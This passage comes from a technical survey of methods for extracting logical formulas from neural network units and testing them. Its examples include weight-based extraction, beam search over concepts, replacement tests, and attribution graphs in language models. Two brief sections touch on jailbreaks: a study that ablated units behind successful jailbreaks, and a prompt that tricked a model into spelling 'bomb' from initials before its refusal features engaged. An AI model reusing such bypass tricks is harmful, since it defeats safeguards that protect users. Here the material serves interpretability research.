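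The circuit with this guarantee got 97.1% of truth tables fully right, fewer than a ReLU network with the same number of units and about half the parameters. It was also sensitive to its settings. Gates have no natural output for inputs between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues found that different ways of filling in those outputs gave results from 57% to 87% in one comparison. In an earlier round of tuning, the best settings reached 87% when the circuit was given hints, computed from the truth table, about which inputs to pair. Among settings that learned the pairs without hints and used an extra layer for copying and negating inputs, the best reached 75%. Widening the circuit helped considerably, while adding layers tended to make it worse.

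Differentiable logic-gate networks also train a mixture of gates at each node, then keep only one. The connections are usually random and fixed, so training chooses only the gates. The finished network needs no multiplication, but a network with many gates can still have a very long formula.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios, who also worked on the stochastic circuit, reverse the order and learn a formula before building the network. Their method works on part of a truth table and repeats four steps:

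1. It estimates how often flipping each input changes whether the current prediction is wrong, and selects a few inputs with the largest effects.
2. It makes a small truth table of the errors over those inputs by majority vote, leaving ties and unseen rows blank.
3. It runs Espresso, the program for shortening formulas described earlier, on that small table.
4. It combines the resulting formula with the current prediction by XOR, which flips the prediction wherever the formula is true.

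Once the formula is complete, the method translates it exactly into a ReLU network, gate by gate.

Because the method measures flips, it can detect inputs that matter only through XOR, even though their Chow parameters are zero. But it needs pairs of examples that differ in a single input, and these become rare as the number of inputs grows. A random sample of 1,000 examples contains roughly 100 such pairs per input when there are 12 inputs, but only about one pair for every two inputs when there are 20.

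Ghoukasian and Kratsios report that, on synthetic tasks, their networks beat conventionally trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings with little data but lost in others. Their method also finished on problems where running Espresso on all the inputs at once exceeded a three-hour limit. The certificate it produces guarantees that the network computes the learned formula on every 0/1 input, but the formula itself may be wrong. Further training by gradient descent may invalidate the certificate, because it can move the weights away from the values that make the gates exact.

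## How is a formula extracted from a unit and checked?

Ghoukasian and Kratsios build their network from a formula, so they know which formula it computes. For a unit trained in the ordinary way, a researcher has to work out the formula from the unit's weights or from a record of when the unit fires. The weights determine the unit's output for every combination of inputs, but they help only if the inputs are features that people understand. A record of firing works with any set of human labels but covers only the combinations that occur in the data.

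### Starting from the weights

An example unit has a bias of −1.4 and six inputs. A feature's typical strength can be, for example, its average value when it is on.

| Feature | Weight | Typical strength | Contribution when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| x₃ | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x₄ | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| x₅ | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| x₆ | −0.4 | 3.0 | −1.2 |

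A feature typically adds its weight times its typical strength to the pre-activation. Feature x₅ has the largest weight but the smallest contribution. A researcher who set every active feature to 1 would wrongly conclude that x₅ fires the unit on its own, because its weight of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 1.4.

The unit fires when the contributions add up to more than 1.4. To remove the negative contribution, we can replace x₆ with the literal NOT x₆, which contributes 1.2 when x₆ is off, and raise the cutoff by 1.2 to 2.6. Every literal now has a positive weight, so we can list the minimal combinations, which pass the cutoff but no longer do if any literal is removed. To check that a combination is minimal, we only need to remove its weakest literal, since removing a stronger one lowers the sum more.

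There are seven minimal combinations. Five combine NOT x₆ with a pair of features: (x₁, x₂), (x₁, x₃), (x₁, x₄), (x₂, x₃) or (x₂, x₄). The other two, "x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃" and "x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄", fire the unit even when x₆ is on. The OR of all seven is an exact DNF for the unit's firing, and it does not contain x₅.

Sparsity shortens the list. The last two combinations matter only when x₆ is on as well, which takes four active features. If at most three are ever on, we can drop them and write the rest as

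NOT x₆ AND ((x₁ AND x₂) OR ((x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄))).

If at most two are ever on, "NOT x₆" can go too.

The logic minimiser Espresso cannot shorten the full seven-term DNF because each minimal combination needs its own AND, for the same reason as in the 21-input majority. A minimiser is useful when some rows are don't-cares, but even then Espresso does not guarantee the shortest formula.

Other formats can be much shorter than a DNF. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method for extracting M-of-N rules, which have the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". The method groups a unit's weights of similar size into clusters and replaces each weight with its cluster's average. It then drops clusters that are too weak to affect whether the unit is active, retrains the biases, and writes a rule for each unit.

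In the example, x₁, x₂ and NOT x₆ form a cluster with an average of 1.13, x₃ and x₄ form one with an average of 0.55, and x₅ drops out. Two strong literals and a weak one add up to 2.82, which passes the cutoff of 2.6, while one strong literal and both weak ones reach only 2.23. The seven ANDs therefore collapse into a single rule:

at least three of x₁, x₂, NOT x₆, (x₃ OR x₄).

This rule is exact, although averaging often introduces errors. Towell and Shavlik also assumed that every unit is close to fully on or fully off, which fits ReLU units poorly.

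A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input at a time. To build one from a unit's weights, a program keeps a running total, ends a branch as soon as the remaining inputs cannot change the output, and merges branches that give the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs. The diagram for the six-input unit has seven tests. The diagram for the 21-input majority has 121, while its DNF has 352,716 terms. However, some threshold functions with very large weights have enormous diagrams in any input order. Diagrams are harder to read than M-of-N rules, but they make exact counting easy. For example, the six-input unit fires on 26 of its 64 input combinations. A program can also compare two diagrams to find exactly how often a unit and a proposed formula disagree.

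Researchers have recently applied weight-based extraction to larger systems. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) derives rules for attention features from pairs of earlier features, including "absence rules", which resemble AND-NOT. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a procedure for proving that a learned circuit, its extracted formula and the target agree on every input in a declared domain.

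Even a proof over on/off inputs depends on which strengths are chosen as typical. If x₁ has strength 5 instead of 4, it contributes 1.5 and fires the unit on its own, even though only two of the 3-of-4 rule's conditions, x₁ and NOT x₆, hold.

### Searching the activations

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas extract formulas from a unit's activations, without using its weights. They studied 512 units from an image classifier, using 1,105 concepts, such as "water" and "blue", that people had marked in a set of images. A unit's active set was the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest. A beam search scores each concept by intersection over union with the active set and keeps the ten best, called the beam. It then attaches one more concept to each of these with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results as the new beam, and repeats until the formulas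 reach a maximum length.

Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that unit had an overlap of 0.17. It included many kinds of sports field but excluded football fields.

Running the search on the example unit, ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), shows what can go wrong.

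| Formula | Overlap, all eight rows equally common | Overlap, each feature on one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| a OR b | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| a AND NOT c | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| (a OR b) AND NOT c | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| (a AND NOT c) OR b | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If the rows are equally common and the beam holds only one formula, the search keeps "a OR b" at the second step and ends at 0.75. It misses the formula that scores 0.80, because that formula extends "a AND NOT c", which scored lower than "a OR b". Each of the two three-letter formulas is wrong on one row. The one that is wrongly true scores higher than the one that is wrongly false, but this order reverses when the features are sparse.

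Beam search cannot find the exact formula, "at least two of a, b, not-c", at any beam width. La Rosa and Gilpin explain in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that these searches usually add one concept at a time and use each concept only once. Formulas built this way are the linear read-once functions described earlier, and many units fire on patterns that no such function matches exactly.

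Within these limits, La Rosa and Gilpin's search is guaranteed to find the best formula. It calculates an upper bound on the score of any extension of a formula, and discards the formula if that bound is below a score that another formula is sure to reach. For example, if a formula is true at 30 of a unit's 100 active locations, adding concepts with AND or AND NOT cannot raise that number, so those extensions cannot score above 0.30. An earlier method, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), also used bounds but guaranteed only the best formula inside the beam.

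On a dataset with 1,198 concepts that often overlap, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as a plain beam search. Its formulas differed from those of beam search for 9% of units in one image classifier, 23% in another and 39% in a third, but the gains were small. In the first classifier, the average overlap for the units with different formulas rose from 0.073 to 0.077. Even the best formula of the permitted form can therefore fit a unit very poorly.

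### Overlap on new data

A search that picks the best of many formulas tends to pick one that fits the sample partly by luck, so researchers measure the overlap again on data that the search did not use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far the measured score can be from the true one. If a search considers N formulas and the sample contains n independent inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula's measured accuracy is within

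√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of its true accuracy. The same bound holds for intersection over union if n counts only the inputs on which the unit or the formula is active.

The number of formulas has little effect on how many inputs are needed, because it appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 concepts, there are about nine billion formulas of up to three concepts. Keeping the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 inputs on which the unit fires for a single formula chosen in advance, and about 5,300 for all nine billion. How rarely the unit fires matters more, since a unit that fires on 0.5% of inputs needs about a million inputs to fire 5,300 times. An error of 0.05 is also about as large as many of the overlap scores above. Neighbouring locations in an image are far from independent, so counting each one as a separate input would make the bound look much tighter than it is.

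Yan and colleagues also rerun the search on 100 random resamples of the data to see how often it returns the same result. With single concepts, the most common result appeared in 79% of resamples on average for one image model, 91% for another and only 28% for a third. Low agreement is a warning, but even high agreement is weak evidence because resampling never adds a combination that the original data lacked.

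A held-out test can also mislead if the unit fires more or less often in the test sample than in the original data. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of inputs, and a rule accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. In a test sample with equal numbers of firing and silent inputs, the overlap is 0.82. On the original data it is 0.08, because the rule accepts 11 times as many silent inputs as firing ones.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found this effect in sparse autoencoders trained on a language model. They looked for features that detect a word-piece's first letter, and compared descriptions by F1, an overlap score that is somewhat higher than intersection over union. On balanced held-out samples, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and rules written by a language model scored 0.73, compared with 0.56 for "starts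 with the letter". On the whole vocabulary, all of them scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Most features did poorly even on a balanced measure. In a random sample of features, 79% received a rule but only 26% passed the held-out test. Asking a language model to judge descriptions of what two features had in common did not help either, since it approved 38% of those that passed a held-out test and 37% of the others.

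The choice of score matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity tests, in which a score should drop when correct labels are removed from a concept or wrong ones are added. Adding labels cannot lower recall, the share of a unit's firing that a formula covers, so a formula that is always true gets perfect recall. Removing half the labels at random barely changes precision, the share of the formula's true cases on which the unit fires. Intersection over union drops in both tests.

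### Combinations missing from the data

Beam search described one image unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". La Rosa and Gilpin's search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" with exactly the same score. The formulas disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, and no image in the dataset shows one, so the data cannot show which formula is right. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the data do test its exclusion of flowers in dining rooms, but it also predicts that the unit would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which the data do not test.

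Rare combinations of features cause the same problem, as with the example unit's row where all three features are on. The shorter formula for the six-input unit assumes at most three active features, and it is wrong when x₁, x₂ and x₆ are on with x₃ or x₄. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, there is a 54% chance that a held-out sample of 50,000 inputs won't include this case, and the wrong formula will get a perfect score.

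A researcher can create the missing inputs. For the six-input unit, 13 tests are enough to check the formula on all 64 rows if the signs of the weights are known. Seven tests turn on only the literals of one minimal combination each, and the unit should fire every time. The other six use the largest combinations on which the formula is false, such as x₃, x₄ and x₅ on with all the others off, and the unit should not fire. Making a literal true never switches the unit off, so these tests determine the remaining rows.

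Mu and Andreas created new inputs more crudely, by pasting words into sentences and patches into images to activate chosen units, and found that the model's predictions changed in predictable ways. This partly answers *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey that criticised them for not validating that their explanations reflect the model. However, a pasted patch can change many other features, so a changed prediction does not confirm every clause of a formula. Switching features on directly gives more control, but a test at one strength is weak evidence about other strengths, and the network may never produce that combination of features by itself.

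### Putting the formula in the unit's place

A replacement test swaps the unit for its formula and measures how much the network's loss, or prediction error, increases. The simplest substitute outputs a constant when the formula is true and zero otherwise. The constant that minimizes squared error is the unit's average output over the inputs where the formula is true.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a demanding version of this test with verbal explanations instead of formulas. They replaced one MLP block of a small language model with a transcoder that had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once. A second language model read each feature's explanation and predicted the feature's activation. When they replaced all the features' activations with these predictions, the loss rose about as much as when they set the block's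 output to zero.

False alarms were the main reason. Explanations that correctly rejected 99% of inactive features would still wrongly mark more than 300 as active, about ten times the number that should be. The actual explanations rejected only about 80% on average, which corresponds to roughly 6,500 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to match how often each feature is active, but this also removed many correct activations. The same problem applies to formulas, so a false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one unit can still ruin the predictions for a whole layer.

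A replacement can also pass the test because the part it replaces hardly matters. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short programs that imitate attention heads, the components that move information between words. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. In one of the three models, however, replacing heads with programs did no better than deleting them until about a quarter had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues conclude that, for the most removable heads, deletion and replacement with a program are interchangeable.

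They also tried programs from the wrong category, which increased perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. The right programs therefore do capture something, but a wrong program can be much worse than deleting the head, so beating one is an easy test. Comparing a formula with deletion is more informative. If deleting a unit raises the loss by 0.010 and replacing it with its formula raises the loss by 0.002, the formula recovers 80% of the unit's effect. If deleting the unit doesn't change the loss, this comparison cannot distinguish a right formula from a wrong one. This is likely when a computation is spread across dozens of units, as in computation in superposition.

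An unchanged model output doesn't show that the substitute has the right values. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept a few of a block's original units and trained a linear map on their output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the block's output was further from its original values. Adding terms made the block's output more accurate but didn't improve the predictions.

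Deliberately changing the symbolic substitute is a stronger test. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy (2026) replaced the process that generates a network's representations with a symbolic equation and found that behaviour stayed largely the same. He also used the symbolic structure to make targeted changes to a language model's behaviour, which would be hard if the description fitted only by coincidence.

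### Rules for when a unit matters

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) introduces Mecharule, a method that searches for rules describing the inputs on which ablating a unit changes whether the model succeeds at a task. Mecharule ablates a unit by setting it to an average value. Its units are single coordinates of an MLP block's output, not ReLU units.

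The method has four steps:

1. It learns rules that separate the model's successes from its failures, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3", some of which a language model proposes.
2. It shortlists units that seem to affect the difference.
3. It ablates groups of units, splits any group that might contain a strong unit, and continues until it reaches single units. It looks for units that flip at least 20% of the outcomes in either the group of examples that match the rule or the group that don't.
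4. For each such unit, it learns a rule that predicts which examples flip.

Sovrano and colleagues tested three language models of up to seven billion parameters on arithmetic and on jailbreaking (getting a model to give harmful answers it should refuse). They found 1,749 influential units. For 399 of them, or 23%, the rule correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual flips on held-out examples. For 97.6% to 100% of the correct sums and successful jailbreaks, at least one of the units reversed the outcome when ablated. These high percentages are less impressive given that each example had between 40 and 945 units that could reverse it, and that one of the models got only 2% of the sums right before ablation.

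As a control, shuffling the success labels before the first step reduced the number of units with good rules from 399 to 124. This supports using real rules to guide the search. The fourth step still used the real flips, so the result does not mean that 124 of the 399 rules are spurious. A search guided by clusters in the model's representations instead of initial rules found 342 units with good rules, so the initial rules helped only modestly.

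Sovrano and colleagues also compared the group search with ablating every shortlisted unit separately. The group search used about 2% as much computation and found 129 of the 133 strongest units, but only 66% of all the influential ones. It can miss a unit whose effect disappears when the search ablates the rest of its group at the same time.

A Mecharule rule can accurately predict when ablating a unit changes the answer and still be the wrong formula for the unit's activity. If a second unit can do the same job, ablating the first changes nothing even when it is strongly active, so the rule is false on inputs where the unit fires. The rule can also be true on inputs where the unit's activation is very low, because replacing that activation with an average one can change the answer. Sovrano and colleagues describe their evidence as showing that a unit is necessary under ablation, not that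 it is sufficient. To test sufficiency, a researcher would have to activate the unit on inputs where it is normally silent and check whether the predicted behaviour appears.

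## Do language and vision models contain logical feature interactions?

Researchers have found features in large models that combine like AND, OR and AND-NOT gates on the inputs they tried. But they rarely tried every on/off combination of those features, and in several of the best-known cases a plain sum of the input features would explain the results equally well.

The early examples came from vision. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, described circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier made of ReLU units. One unit detected cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Another detected dog heads facing either way by merging detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. The dog-head unit is probably close to a true OR, because a head at one place in an image rarely faces both ways, so the two inputs are nearly exclusive. The car unit is harder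 to classify because a unit with positive weights on three parts could need all three, any two or just one to activate, depending on the bias and how strongly each part detector fires.

### A two-step lookup

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP units. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for a single prompt.

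When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to excite features that promote the word "Austin". The graph alone does not show whether the Austin features compute "Texas AND capital", the obvious formula, or "Texas OR capital". If two inputs are both on at strength 1, each contributes 1 to both ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is an AND, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which fires on an OR, because the two units differ only in their bias.

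To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting those general features instead led to answers that were not capitals. When they inhibited the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

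The swap is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The evidence for an AND is much weaker, because inhibiting a feature here means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. That can make an OR look like an AND:

| Unit | Both inputs at 1 | x₁ set to 0 | x₁ set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

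The model's answers don't require an AND unit either. Suppose the Texas features add one point to the score of every Texan city, the capital features add one point to every capital, and the model picks the word with the highest score. Austin gets two points and wins. Pushing the Texas features below zero would then put Austin behind the other capitals, as happened in the experiment. Recording the Austin features with each group either left on or set to zero, in all four combinations, would help distinguish an AND unit from simple addition, but Lindsey and colleagues do not report these measurements.

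They also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their case studies from these successes. They acknowledge that part of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, where direct effects must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Anthropic has since used the same tools to study multi-step reasoning in two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

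### Adding digits

Addition allows a much more complete test, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey and colleagues tested all of them and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They found "lookup table" features. One of these fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, this feature supplies the last digit while other features indicate a sum near 92, and together they produce 95.

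The asummability test shows why a network would need lookup features. No single unit can read the last digits of both numbers and fire exactly when they add up to 5. It would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums contain the same digits in the same positions, so no weights can separate them. A network can instead detect individual pairs, such as "1 and 4", and combine the pair detectors with an OR.

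The same test shows that the 6-and-9 feature is more than a simple AND. It responds to either order, so its true points include 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, while 6 + 6 and 9 + 9 should be false. The two true points and the two false points again have equal totals. A feature that read only each number's last digit, with separate inputs for the left and right numbers, could not fire on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 without also firing on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. An earlier computation must therefore produce part of this pattern.

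The grid of 10,000 sums shows when the feature fires on such prompts, but only interventions can show what the feature does. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in an academic citation, where the model could work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number, 36. The model predicted 1995, but when they replaced the feature with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998, as the formula implies. The 6-and-9 feature also fired in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The letters of its formula can therefore stand for numbers that don't appear in the text.

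### Refusing by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that promote an apology. Features that fire on almost any user question excite this group, and features for familiar people and topics inhibit it. This suggests the formula "user question AND NOT known entity".

Three of the four rows in the formula's truth table have a matching prompt. The model responds that it cannot find a record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays, and answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. If the Batkin prompt is an unfinished sentence instead of a user's question, the model gives a made-up answer, pickleball. However, these natural prompts differ in many features besides the two in the formula.

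Interventions gave mixed results. Strengthening the known-entity features on the Batkin question made the model name a random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes led to answers like "Hypothetical". But switching on the features for unfamiliar names did not cause a refusal on the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use strengths well above the features' normal activations, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

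The inhibition is a matter of degree, as in the example unit. Some "can't answer" features stay weakly active on the Jordan question, so the AND-NOT formula is wrong about whether they fire, although it gives the correct direction of the effect. Degree also matters for the model's mistakes. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active on his name, and inhibiting these features strongly enough made the model refuse.

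Another refusal example fills in more of the truth table. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will write one for either substance alone. If it would also advertise a cleaner containing neither, then its refusal behaves as an AND of the two substances. This does not establish that any feature inside the model computes that AND.

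In a transformer, the interaction between two features also depends on where in the text each is active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked the model into spelling out "bomb" from the initials of other words. Just after the model wrote the word, features for bombs and for requests for instructions were both active, but features for harmful requests were barely active. Switching on a feature for "make a bomb" at that point could cause an immediate refusal, whereas general bomb features did not make refusal the most likely response at any strength tried. The likely reason is that attention had not yet combined the two pieces of information at one position. A formula such as "bomb AND instructions" therefore has to specify where each feature must be active.

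### Telling AND, OR and ADDER apart

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classified the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, as AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its senders. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately to a sum.

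Their method compares a run of the model on a clean text with a run on a corrupted text. The clean text might be a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted text changes a name so that the right continuation is different. "Noising" starts from the clean run and replaces one sender's activation with its corrupted value. "Denoising" starts from the corrupted run and restores one clean activation. With two senders, the gates respond as follows:

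| Gate | Both clean | One clean | Neither clean | Noising one has an effect | Denoising one has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

A connection that only noising finds is therefore labelled AND, one that only denoising finds is labelled OR, and one that both find is labelled ADDER. Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

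For two senders, noising and denoising together cover the whole truth table. With k ≥ 3 senders, changing one at a time from either starting point covers 2k + 2 of the 2ᵏ rows, or 22 of 1,024 when k is 10. Gates that depend on the middle rows can then get the wrong label. The example unit fires when at least two of a, b and not-c are true. It still fires when noising makes one of three true literals false, and it stays silent when denoising makes one of three false literals true, so neither test changes whether it fires. If the method judges by output instead, it would label the unit AND, because noising lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.5 or less while denoising leaves it at 0.

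How often each gate occurs depends on the method used to find the connections. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and keeps those whose effect is above a cutoff, gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, gave far more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, also gave few OR connections. The similar numbers of AND and OR connections under ACDC may have little to do with GPT-2, because Chen and colleagues chose noising and denoising circuits of about equal size. AND connections appear in only one of these circuits and OR connections only in the other, so circuits of about equal size must have about equal numbers of each.

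Which components each gate joins is more informative. On the task with Mary and John, AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and a head that looks at the previous word. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which act as backups for each other. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers and had the largest effect on the output.

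Two later papers use the same three gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) separates them in the same way. *CLUE* (2025), which tries to make models forget chosen information, converts ADDER gates into OR gates in the circuit to forget and into AND gates in the circuit to keep. This conversion makes the circuits easier to treat as logic, but it discards how much each input contributes. When an ADDER loses one of two equal inputs, half of the effect remains, whereas an OR would keep all of it and an AND none.

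As of December 2026, no published study appears to have switched several learned features in a large language model through every on/off combination and compared the results with a formula. The number of runs is manageable for small formulas, since two groups of features need four runs per prompt and ten groups need 1,024. It is harder to choose realistic feature strengths and combinations.

### Circuits made of ordinary units

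All these descriptions depend on which parts are chosen, and transcoder features only approximate the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead studied the original MLP units of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model. They looked for small sets of units that control whether the model matches a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are".

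They judged each set with two tests. If they replaced every unit outside the set with its average activation, the model should still choose the right verb. If they replaced the units in the set instead, the model should lose that ability. A set of about 200 units passed both tests almost perfectly, making it about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier work had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because it used the outputs of the MLP block, which already mix the contributions of many units. Circuits built from the units' own activations were about 100 times smaller.

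Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 units with large contributions to the answer "Austin" and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Multiplying the activations in a group by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas units again produced the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single unit that promotes capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

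A small circuit may still have long formulas, because each of its units may have thousands of inputs. The attribution method replaces every nonlinear step with a linear approximation that holds at one model input, so it measures contributions on only one row of a truth table and does not provide the formulas.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues (2025), instead studies language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. If a unit has only five nonzero weights, a researcher can check all 32 rows of its truth table. But these models have to be trained specially, so their circuits may differ from those of ordinary models.

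### Units that multiply

Llama, like many other current models, doesn't use ReLUs. It replaces max(0, z) with a smooth function called SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has the same sign as z but is only slightly negative when z is negative. If the example unit used SiLU, its output would still be positive on the same four rows. But on the four rows where the ReLU version outputs 0, it would be between −0.19 and −0.26, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.05 on the weakest firing row. Whether the output is above zero would therefore no longer determine which rows matter to later units.

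Llama's units are also gated, which means that each one multiplies two weighted sums after applying SiLU to the first:

output = SiLU(z₁) · z₂

Gating makes some logic gates easier to implement. With on/off inputs, SiLU(x₁) · x₂ is 0.73 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so it is exactly AND up to scale. A gated unit can also fire on XOR, which a ReLU unit cannot do. SiLU(x₁ − x₂) · (x₁ − x₂) outputs 0.73 when only x₁ is on, 0.27 when only x₂ is on, and 0 in the other two cases. In general, a gated unit's output is positive when its two sums have the same sign, so its firing pattern depends on two threshold functions and may not be a threshold function itself.

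Negative outputs can carry meaning too, so Arora and colleagues mark each unit in their circuits with a plus or minus sign. A transcoder approximates gated units with features that each apply a cutoff to a single weighted sum, which hides these differences, so a formula over its features may look like threshold logic even where the model multiplies.

### XORs that probes can read

One strange piece of evidence for logic in language models concerns XORs of unrelated features. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, began as an attempt to disprove researcher Rohin Shah's suggestion that networks often compute XORs, but reached the same conclusion as Shah.

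The experiment used true and false statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated. The author put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each statement, ran them through Llama-2-13B, and fitted linear probes for various properties to the model's activations at the final period. A probe for "the speaker is Alice XOR the statement contains 'not'" was almost perfectly accurate, although the model has no evident use for that combination.

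A probe that can read both features can score 75% on XOR by using their OR, which agrees with XOR on three of the four rows of the truth table. The author ruled out this explanation by subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and doing the same for the statements without negation. This removes the difference that a probe for "not" would use. With only the speaker left to read, the probe should score 50% on the XOR, but it still succeeded. Overlap between training and test data does not explain the result either. A statement and its negation have the same city and speaker but opposite XOR values, so a probe that memorised the city would tend to get the XOR wrong.

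Other attempts had weaker results, so the effect is not universal. One commenter tested a different model on the XOR of the speaker and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes classified each property with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR, which a probe could achieve by computing OR instead. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, another commenter found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, and only at one stage of training.

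Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right:

- The XOR could be an accident of having many nonlinear units, since even random layers can support readouts of AND, from which a probe can build XOR. However, when the author shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B, probes could still read both features but did no better than 75% on the XOR. A readout could still exist and be too faint to find from 2,400 training statements.
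- The model may compute useful features that happen to correlate with the combination, and a probe can add up their weak signals. The author thought this the most likely explanation but was not satisfied with it.
- Two features may interfere with each other, so that the model represents one slightly differently when the other is on. A systematic difference of this kind is all that a probe needs.
- The model may compute many combinations in early layers because some will turn out to be useful later. XOR with "not" could be one of these, since negation reverses whether a statement is true.

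XOR directions could make ordinary probes unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on texts where b is always off. On those texts, a and "a XOR b" are identical, so the probe may use both directions. Write a as 1 or −1, and let the two directions have strengths p and q. A standard probe then outputs (p² + q²)·a on the training texts. When b is on, "a XOR b" is the opposite of a, so the output becomes (p² − q²)·a. If p and q are equal, the output is zero and the probe fails. If the direction for a is twice as strong as the XOR direction, the probe is still right and keeps 60% of its margin. In the Llama experiment, the two original features varied more strongly than their XOR, which may be why probes often work on new kinds of text.

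The post reports no intervention on the XOR direction, so it does not show that the model uses the XOR. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims.

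## What is lost when a graded activation is treated as true or false?

Any yes-or-no description of a unit needs a cutoff, the minimum output at which the unit counts as "on". For the example unit, ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 0.5), the formula changes each time the cutoff rises past one of the unit's four positive outputs.

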